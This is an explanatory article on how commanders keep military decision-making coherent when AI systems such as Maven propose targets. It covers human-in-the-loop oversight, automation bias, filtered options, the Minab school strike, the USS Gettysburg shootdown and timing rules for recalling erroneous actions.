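# How commanders can restore coherent decision-making in AI-enabled military operations

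## Commanders, intent and military AI: the background

An AI-enabled operation is a military operation in which AI or automated systems supply, rank or act on the information that people use to make decisions. These systems range from software that proposes targets to air-defence batteries that can fire by themselves. They work within a much older arrangement, in which a commander decides what a force should achieve, a staff turns that into plans and orders, and units carry the orders out. Decision-making becomes incoherent when the staff's beliefs about the battlefield differ from the assumptions behind the software's output, and the resulting orders no longer serve what the commander wanted. The commander is responsible for restoring coherence, sometimes within minutes. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this task predates AI.

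### One decision cycle

Soldiers often describe decision-making as a loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, coined the term "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), and the side that completes the loop faster has an advantage, as Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report of May 2026.

In a real headquarters, different staff handle each step of the loop. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the steps for air strikes, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East.) The commander asks for options for a given scenario. Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings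 such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders telling each unit what to hit. After the strikes, analysts assess the damage and the cycle begins again.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, and it guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Suppose a brigade has to get a relief column across a river by noon. The plan lists enemy vehicles near the bridge for destruction, while the intent is to keep the bridge usable until the column has crossed. A subordinate who finds one of those vehicles on the bridge can tell from the intent, though not from the plan, not to blow it up there. Mission command relies on this kind of judgment. The commander gives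 the intent and the limits, and subordinates decide how to carry out the intent.

Decision authority is the right to order or forbid an action. A named person holds it or delegates it within limits. For example, the brigade commander might let her artillery officers fire at will east of the river but reserve for herself the decision on any strike close to the bridge. Tempo is the rate at which a force decides and acts, relative to events and to the enemy. A staff that needs an hour for each decision has a high tempo against an enemy who needs three hours, but a low tempo against one who needs ten minutes.

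A target list can be correct in every entry and still fail to serve the commander's intent. Defense One reports that Joshi sees this problem in current American targeting, which he says has "operational excellence" but lacks a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war.

### Where machines enter the cycle

Decision-support systems gather data and propose assessments, targets or plans for people to accept or reject. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. It began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage by computer vision. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and generates courses of action, including the direction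 of attack and the munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it replaced eight or nine separate systems and that a commander can now choose a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. Working across separate systems was slow, but each transfer presumably gave somebody a chance to recheck the detection.

Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven does. Klare writes that combining Maven with Claude, Anthropic's model, lets commanders generate target lists by category, rank them, and get new lists within minutes of a strike. Defense One gives Claude a less direct role in targeting, as an interface that helps coordinate other components, several of which are older than any language model. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI. The difference between the accounts matters to anyone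 who has to check the output, because a detection model that mistakes a bus for a launcher needs a different check from a language model that summarises a correct detection badly.

Weapons with automatic functions have existed for decades. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but only within a narrow range of conditions and against parameters a person set in advance. Some of these weapons have two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the machine detects and tracks targets, and a person must order each shot. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it. The American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has both modes.

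How much a weapon does by itself is partly a choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, markets it as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target.

The newest military AI systems are agents, software that carries out a task in several steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Just Security reports that Scale AI, a contractor, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that go beyond collecting and correlating information to "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for commanders, and Stanley promised that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision,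 according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Agents make advice harder to separate from action, because an agent that redirects a drone for a better view, queries a database and drops three candidates from a list has already shaped the decision before a person sees any proposal.

### In the loop and on the loop

A machine with a human in the loop can't act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. Just Security matches the first arrangement to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and the second, more loosely, to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

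People use phrases such as "human in the loop" carelessly. The Washington think tank CSIS observed in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that those words never appear in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. They don't appear in the 2023 version either. Pentagon officials nonetheless assured Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, applies the phrase to systems in which a human initiates the action. It looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. It also raises the possibility that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", while warning of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

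In either position, the person is only as useful as the checking he or she does. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it does not report. For example, an officer may approve a wrong target because the software ranked it first, or a radar operator may overlook an aircraft because no alarm sounded. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, told a newspaper that this bias could make approval "a mere formality". Klare, who quotes her, applies the term to growing reliance on AI targeting in general. That is too broad, since a staff can rely heavily on a machine and still check it well.

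### Iran and the "AI-first" strategy

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, which Klare reports, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That comes to about 340 a day, or one every four minutes or so. The machinery can apparently go faster. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said that his headquarters had built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran, as Lyngaas reports. All of these are officials' own figures for volume, and they give no idea of how many targets were the right ones or how many a machine had proposed. A strike that hit a girls' school in the city of Minab on the first day brought the question to Congress, although the United States has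 not disclosed whether it used AI in that strike, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*

The Pentagon had set its direction before the war. Its AI strategy, a January 2026 memo, promised "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In June, a presidential memorandum told the military and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI further (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets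 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines.

Supervision has grown more slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October. Officials on six of the projects had identified risks in operational use, KJZZ reports. Officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and those on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and includes some early-stage projects, but the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, a shortage that affects the whole department.

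### What Directive 3000.09 requires of commanders

The main American rule on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

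Several of its provisions concern intent. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended; if it can't, it must break off the engagement or obtain further operator input. The interface must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The definition of an "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the commander's intent allows.

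Combatant commanders, who head the major US commands, must use these weapons only in ways that match the design, testing, operator training and approval, and must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised defences against sudden or massed attack. A commander needs specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside those exceptions. Switching a battery to a more automatic mode, or sending it on a new kind of mission, can therefore exceed a commander's authority.

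The US government prefers to leave the word "appropriate" without a fixed meaning. American diplomats called it deliberately flexible in 2016, Just Security notes, and in Geneva in March 2026 they again declined to accept fixed thresholds for human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Just Security also describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The text leaves open whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, because the commander selected a formation that no longer exists.

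A larger gap is that the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, that leaves out many AI agents and software such as Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire on them. The law of war still binds commanders who act on the output of these systems.

It is a little uncertain whether the 2023 text still stands. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed in March that the January memo had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. However, Lyngaas reported in May that the directive remained in effect, and the June presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. That order would make little sense if the directive's central rule had already been removed. The 90 days ran out in early September, and no reissued version had become public by early December. One may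 still exist, since the Pentagon approved its April targeting doctrine without public notice.

### Does final approval amount to control?

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions.

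In support of that view, Human Rights Watch's June statement, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that control is meaningful only if a system's speed and scale stay within human cognitive capacities. Decision-support systems also shape the choice by filtering and ranking information before the approver sees it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls this a restructuring of human judgment.

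Officials respond that people make the decisions. Hegseth told the Senate, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and Cooper has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* adds that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike, and Army doctrine keeps the commander as the final approval authority. A bipartisan House bill from July would require by law that humans make decisions on lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

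Much of this answer is about responsibility, but a commander can be responsible for a decision he had no real chance to examine. The critics are therefore right on the logic, though it is harder to tell whether their description fits the Iran campaign. At a thousand targets a day, a single reviewer working round the clock would have less than a minute and a half for each, while twenty would have almost half an hour. The quality of review also depends on what reviewers can see besides the machine's output and how often they reject a target. The official assurances don't include this information or the number of reviewers.

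Approval is also only one point in the cycle. A commander who doubts what is arriving there has five measures to hand:

- Restating the intent gives staff and subordinates the purpose afresh, so that they can test current orders and machine proposals against it.
- Slowing the tempo gains time for checking, and its strictest form is a hold, an order that suspends a class of actions while sensing and planning continue.
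- Reconciliation compares what people and machines currently take an object or situation to be, with the grounds for each reading, before anyone acts on either.
- Moving decision authority gives the right to order or forbid an action to another person or level of command.
- Fallback reduces the machine's role to a lower level of automation, down to manual working.

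## What coherent decision-making means and how its loss shows

All five measures have drawbacks, usually the time they take, so a commander first needs a way to tell whether decision-making has gone wrong. Decision-making is coherent when three relations hold at once.

People have to share an understanding of the situation, though they don't need identical knowledge. In the river-crossing example, the engineers know things about the bridge that the artillery doesn't, but both have to know that the relief column needs it, and each must be able to predict roughly what the other will do.

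Human and machine readings have to refer to the same thing, and somebody has to reconcile them. If a scout reports a broken-down lorry on the bridge while the software lists a missile launcher there, the staff must first establish that these are the same vehicle, seen at the same time. Then, before anyone shoots, they must compare the evidence for each reading: what the scout saw and from how far away, and which sensor the software used and when.

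Actions have to serve the commander's intent. Any one of the three relations can fail while the others hold. For example, the scout, the staff and the software might all correctly identify a launcher, but the strike that destroys it also destroys the bridge the column was about to use.

### Awareness, accuracy, speed and agreement

Coherence requires more than situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening. Two officers can both know that an enemy battalion is moving north, but one may think it is retreating while the other thinks it is about to attack.

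Coherence is also different from accuracy. If a scout and a software system independently mistake an enemy's dummy launcher for a real one, a staff that compares their reports may be coherent and still wrong. Two units with accurate maps are incoherent if each assumes that the other is guarding the ford. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%.

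A fast headquarters isn't necessarily coherent either, since it can issue contradictory orders quickly. AI can also make a plan look more settled than it is. According to a short learning note from the Royal Australian Air Force, AI speeds up planning but can hide hard choices, because an internally consistent plan may still leave open what matters most and which risks to accept.

Agreement is the easiest of these to mistake for coherence. If ten officers endorse a target after reading the same database entry, the commander still has only one piece of evidence. Reconciliation requires people to compare their grounds, so unexamined agreement doesn't meet the definition. Coherence is still distinct from accuracy, because the enemy can fool a staff that makes this comparison properly, as happened with the dummy launcher.

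### A common display and a common understanding

Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argued in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the common practice of giving everyone in a headquarters the same screen doesn't by itself produce shared understanding. A display improves what people can see, but they also need to agree on what the information means and how to respond. People who look at the same data can reach incompatible conclusions because they work under different assumptions, authorities and incentives. Farnell thinks AI can make shared understanding harder to reach, since it filters and weights information before anyone discusses it, and the options it generates may reflect the habits of a single service.

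In his hypothetical example, an adversary declares a three-day maritime exclusion zone around an island chain, and the combatant commander must offer the president options: contest the zone, signal presence without entering it, or stay outside and apply pressure elsewhere. A staff that immediately asks an AI system for the best course of action has skipped asking what the president wants to achieve and how much risk of escalation is acceptable. The system may return technically sound options that the services then interpret differently because they never agreed on the problem.

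Farnell offers little evidence for any of this. His one historical case is January 1991, when coalition forces quickly dismantled Iraq's command network, which he credits to their shared mental models. But the coalition had also had more than five months to prepare, and he doesn't compare it with a similar force that lacked shared understanding. He refers to "research and operational experience" without citing any. His basic point still holds, because a single case of two people reading the same screen differently shows that a shared display doesn't guarantee shared understanding. The essay doesn't establish how often AI tools create such differences. Farnell acknowledges that the tools can also expose disagreement, and he advises leaders to ask which assumptions a system makes visible and where interpretations differ across the force.

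### Signs that a commander can observe

A commander cannot observe understanding directly and has to infer it from how people behave. Two works from safety research, both older than current AI systems, help with this.

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, described four modes of control in *Human Reliability Analysis* (1993). In strategic control, people choose actions with the wider goal and the longer term in mind. In tactical control, they follow a plan or a known procedure without looking as far ahead. In opportunistic control, they respond to whatever stands out most. In scrambled control, their choices are close to random, as in a panic. People tend to move towards scrambled control when they feel short of time or can't predict what will happen next.

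A staff that jumps from alert to alert and has stopped mentioning the purpose of the operation has probably slipped into opportunistic control. Software can make this harder to notice, because officers who work steadily down a ranked list seem to be following a procedure even if they take each action only because it is next on the list.

David Woods and Matthieu Branlat described three ways in which organisations and other adaptive systems break down, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (2011):

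- In decompensation, problems arrive faster than the organisation can respond, and it uses up its reserves. Performance can look normal until the reserves run out.
- In working at cross-purposes, each part does what makes sense locally, and the parts undo each other's work.
- In getting stuck in outdated behaviours, people go on doing what used to work after conditions have changed.

Put into the terms of a headquarters, these ideas suggest the following signs.

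| What the commander notices | What may have gone wrong | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two staff cells give incompatible accounts of one event | People no longer share an understanding | One cell has a newer report |
| Units keep asking what the same order means | Units can't connect the order to the intent | Poor radio links or bad drafting |
| Staff can't say why an option ranks first, except that the software put it there | Nobody has compared human and machine readings | The briefer didn't do the analysis |
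| One vehicle appears twice on the display | Readings that seem to concern two objects concern one | The display is slow to merge tracks |
| One unit blocks a road that another needs | Units are working at cross-purposes | The commander accepted the trade-off |
| Work continues on a task after its purpose has gone | The staff are stuck in an outdated plan | The order to stop is still on its way |
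| Each answer takes longer than the last, and nobody is free to help | The staff are running out of reserves | A short peak in the workload |
| Staff have rejected no machine proposal for hours | People are approving without checking | The proposals are good |

These signs are inferences from general theories of control and failure, and neither work tested them in an AI-enabled headquarters. Any one of them is a reason for a commander to ask a question. Several at once, in different cells, are harder to dismiss. The last sign in the table is the hardest to interpret, because good software and careless review look the same to the commander. To tell them apart, someone has to check the grounds for a few approvals.

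### Options that never reach the commander

Most of these signs depend on visible friction, but *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a failure that may produce none. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the term "triage trap" for a workflow in which AI determines which options reach the commander before he or she weighs any of them. The system searches the imagery, ranks what it finds and passes up a single "best" target, dropping competing explanations and other possible targets. The commander then has only one option to approve and may not realise that there were alternatives.

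Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. In automation bias, as he defines it, the commander sees several targets and picks the wrong one because the machine recommended it. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other targets. The usual definition of automation bias is broader and makes this distinction less clear, since it also covers a radar operator who overlooks an aircraft because no alarm sounded. But that operator could have looked at the radar, whereas a commander who receives a filtered list may have nothing else to look at. Being more sceptical won't show that commander the missing options. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require that systems show competing hypotheses, alternative targets and uncertainty in certain decisions, even if this takes somewhat longer.

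Talbert's main illustration comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring hotel surveillance feeds for people from the opposing team. One of them put on a simple disguise, lowered his head and left by a side exit. The system gave that feed a lower priority and promoted others with more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that the man had left, and then recognised him by his uneven gait. One exercise can't show how common the problem is, but in this case recovery needed a second source and a person with access to the raw footage.

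He also proposes that whoever authorises a strike should first state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment. This would expose an officer who knows only that the software ranked the target first, but not one whose reason is clear and plausible but false.

### The Minab school strike

The strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran campaign, is a hard test for the definition because the reviewers apparently agreed with one another. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, and its details could change because the Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report. In mid-October, officials planned to hold the report until after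 the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, counts at least 156, of whom 120 were children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) says the Iranian authorities gave a total of 168, but CNN says Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

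#### An outdated record

The failure began with an entry in the American targeting database that still listed the school as a military facility. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. It also had its own website, according to Military Times.

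In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The first relation in the definition had already failed, because the analyst knew something that the people who built target lists did not.

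#### Fewer checks and less time

Specialists in civilian harm might have caught the error. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping the civilian presence around a target before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one and that nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the missing review on the staff cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. These reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

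The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Planners had only days to assess and approve the targets because negotiations had collapsed shortly beforehand, according to a summary of Bloomberg's findings in The New Indian Express. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's objectives. With Maven, they did much of this in several minutes, including the check on whether actions served the intent.

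#### What people expected of Maven

The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir denies that its software had this role. A spokesperson said that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence ...", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract. If the officials are right, these personnel relied on a check that nobody was making.

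Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the classification of the target as military stayed high throughout. An optional procedure, target vetting, checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it here.

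#### The warnings

CNN's sources contradict this account's suggestion that the commanders had no warning. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for re-verification.

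Both accounts can be true. An alert that a record is old does not show that the building is now a school, so reviewers could have dismissed the alert and remained confident in the classification. From the alert, the commanders would still have known that their confidence rested on a record nobody had checked recently. Without the Pentagon's report, we cannot know who saw which alert, or whether the Minab entry had one.

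#### Agreement without coherence

The Minab strike therefore does not meet the definition, even though the human reviewers and the software agreed. Both seem to have relied on the same entry, so comparing their conclusions would not have exposed an error in it, and nobody checked the entry against the site itself. An officer asked for Talbert's one-sentence rationale could have immediately answered that the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. The attack also did not serve its purpose of paralysing Iran's military before it could respond.

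The case resembles the triage trap because the people approving the strike never learned that the building might be a school. But that possibility had been lost years before any AI ranked the target, because a database was not connected. Talbert's remedy of making systems show competing hypotheses would have helped only if the software had access to the 2019 note or recent images.

Accounts disagree on how much blame AI deserves. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans were responsible because they had supplied Maven with stale data. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that the target-selection process was at fault, while the officials cited by Bloomberg list overreliance on AI among several causes. These views differ less than they seem to. On the public evidence, the software didn't misidentify the building, so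 a better image classifier would not necessarily have prevented the strike. The software contributed by letting a small staff process an enormous list and by leading some of them to think it had already checked the list.

Palantir later changed Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that new functions recheck the underlying intelligence, look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible response to Minab, but one anonymous account doesn't show how many bad entries the functions miss. They might also encourage the reliance on Maven that caused trouble before, because staff now have more reason to assume it has checked the intelligence.

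### What a commander can detect from headquarters

A commander can detect disagreement and confusion from headquarters, though not necessarily quickly, by noticing conflicting accounts or units asking the same question twice. Even when everybody agrees, she can detect gaps in the checking, such as outdated images of a target, a skipped review or a dismissed alert. According to published accounts, the missing civilian-harm review and the alerts about old intelligence at Minab were both visible in principle. Neither would have identified the school, but together they were grounds for doubting a target list that had been presented to its approvers with so much confidence.

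She can't detect a false premise that all her sources share, or an option that a filter removed before the list reached her. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all read the same entry. Some evidence has to come from outside the record, such as a new image, an analyst who hasn't seen the classification, or a public source. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, and the school's website was public. A human reading independent of the machine's can also be wrong, and people sometimes disregard good evidence against their own reading, as the crew of USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner.

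The results of a strike are another outside source, if they reach the people choosing the next targets. CNN reports that within a week of the attack, the first two stages of damage assessment had indicated that the United States hit the school. The third stage, in which analysts examine all the intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said the internal investigation was meant to replace that stage because the case needed an independent inquiry. But CNN's sources said that Central Command had also restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, so most of those still choosing targets in Iran could not see it, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

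## How long a commander has before failure cannot be undone

Detecting a problem helps a commander only if someone can still stop or reverse the action. The latest moment at which anyone can do so is the last recall point. Each action has its own, so a headquarters running fifty strikes has fifty of them. The timing also depends on the equipment. A gun crew loses control of a shell when the gun fires, but crews can destroy some missiles in flight or cut off their guidance until a few seconds before impact.

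### What makes an action irreversible

Physical acts are the plainest case, since nobody can undo a missile's impact.

A commitment of forces becomes irreversible once the forces can't get back in time, even if they have taken no losses. Suppose the brigade at the river sends its only reserve battalion south at eight o'clock, then turns out to need it at the bridge by noon. The battalion can turn round as late as ten and still arrive in time. By eleven it is three hours' march away and would arrive too late, even though it is intact and its radios work.

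The timing of enemy and political responses is harder to predict. If the brigade shells a village by mistake and a neighbouring state closes its airspace in protest, the brigade can stop shelling at once, but it can't reverse the neighbour's decision. The last recall point comes some time before the neighbour reacts, and the commander may not know when that will be. The safest assumption is that the last recall point coincides with the act itself.

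### Five minutes in the Red Sea

In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet. The ship used Aegis, an automated command and weapons-control system much older than current AI, so the case is evidence about time pressure rather than AI.

According to the Navy investigation described in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's crew mistook Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for threats and fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The first destroyed a jet after its two aviators had ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

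People noticed the error quickly. At 11:25 the carrier strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

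Several last recall points passed in that time. The first jet may have been beyond saving by the time anyone realised what was happening, but its crew could still eject, and did so about three seconds before impact, according to an unnamed source quoted by Fox News. The second jet's crew saw the first explosion before they saw the second missile launch, TWZ reports, so a hold that took effect immediately after the first hit might have prevented the second shot. The window for that hold was a minute at most. The third jet was still safe, and an order could have protected it until the ship fired at it.

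It is unclear whether anyone switched off the second missile. The Washington Times (2025) reports that it "deactivated before impact". The jet's crew told investigators they watched its motor burn out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water. From the target, a missile that has run out of energy looks much the same as one that someone has switched off.

A commander who has just made an irreversible error can usually still correct the next shot, the next sortie and the next day's list. After the jet was lost, the strike group stayed deployed until May 2025. There were no deaths or major injuries, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The Navy found that a fault involving Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the system that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones, also affected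 other ships. TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. Some of this came too slowly for the people at risk, and aircrew complained to investigators that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat.

### The timing condition

A corrective measure can work only if it takes effect before the last recall point:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to relay the order + time for it to take effect < time to the last recall point*

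Both sides start from the moment the error begins. The following numbers are invented.

| | Air-defence engagement | Target list |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 70 seconds | 30 hours |
| Time to decide | 30 seconds | 6 hours |
| Time to relay the order | 20 seconds | 4 hours |
| Time for it to take effect | 10 seconds | 24 hours |
| **Total** | **130 seconds** | **64 hours** |
| **Time to the last recall point** | **150 seconds** | **72 hours** |

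In the first case, a battery wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as hostile and will fire 150 seconds later. The order to cancel the launch arrives at 130 seconds, with 20 to spare. If the officer who notices the error needs permission from another headquarters, which adds 40 seconds, the order arrives at 170 seconds, too late to stop the launch. But if the missile flies for 40 seconds and the crew can destroy it until five seconds before impact, the last recall point moves to 185 seconds. The slower order then still saves the aircraft, provided that destroying the missile takes no longer than cancelling the launch.

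In the second case, software adds 200 sites from an outdated database to a target list, and aircraft will strike them in 72 hours. The commander has analysts recheck every site, which takes 24 hours. If the staff notice the problem after 40 hours instead of 30, the total rises to 74 hours and the recheck can't finish before the strikes. But the commander could instead remove all 200 sites from the list. If that takes an hour, the total is 51 hours. Commanders may therefore still have time for a cruder, faster measure when it is too late for a careful one.

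Having days to act doesn't help if nobody notices the problem. At Minab, the strike came more than six years after the analyst's note about the school. Aboard the Gettysburg and the Truman, people noticed the problem within a minute or so, then spent the remaining time deciding and relaying.

### Marking the point in advance

Military planners have long had tools for finding these moments before an operation starts. A decision point is an event, area, line or point on the battlefield at which a commander will have to make a decision. Small Wars Journal's *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* explains that it shows when and where a decision is due and will have the most effect, but leaves the choice to the commander. The decision point has to come before the last recall point, because the order needs time to arrive and take effect. In the air-defence example, the order must go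 out by the 120th second.

Intelligence staff give each request for information a deadline, the latest time at which the information would be useful. In the air-defence case the deadline is at 90 seconds, because the commander needs 30 seconds to decide. For the recheck of the target list, it is at hour 38. Even a perfect satellite image is too late for a full recheck if it arrives at hour 45, although it could still get one site removed from the list.

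Abort criteria are conditions, set in advance, under which a force calls off a mission or the commander reconsiders it. The US Army uses them in air assaults, where helicopters land troops near an objective and a change in the weather or the loss of a few aircraft can ruin the plan. A comparable criterion for a machine-generated target list might be that no strike goes ahead if the latest image of the site is more than 30 days old. The staff would then not have to argue about each old image while aircraft waited.

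The British government published Edition B of NATO's main planning doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2026), in June. The British version of the previous edition, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2021), requires planners to assess the risk in each assumption and decide whether it needs a branch, an alternative plan in case the assumption fails. If planning assumptions change significantly once the operation has begun, planning starts again. In an AI-enabled operation, one such assumption is that the target database is current.

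That edition also has a rule of thumb for dividing time. Planners estimate the available time by assuming the worst case, and each headquarters in turn should use no more than a third of what remains to reach its decisions. With 72 hours available, the first headquarters gets 24, the second gets 16 of the remaining 48, and the units below have 32 left. The rule is for planning rather than emergency orders, but the reason for it also applies to a recall, because the longer a senior headquarters spends deciding, the less time is left for the people who have to carry out the order.

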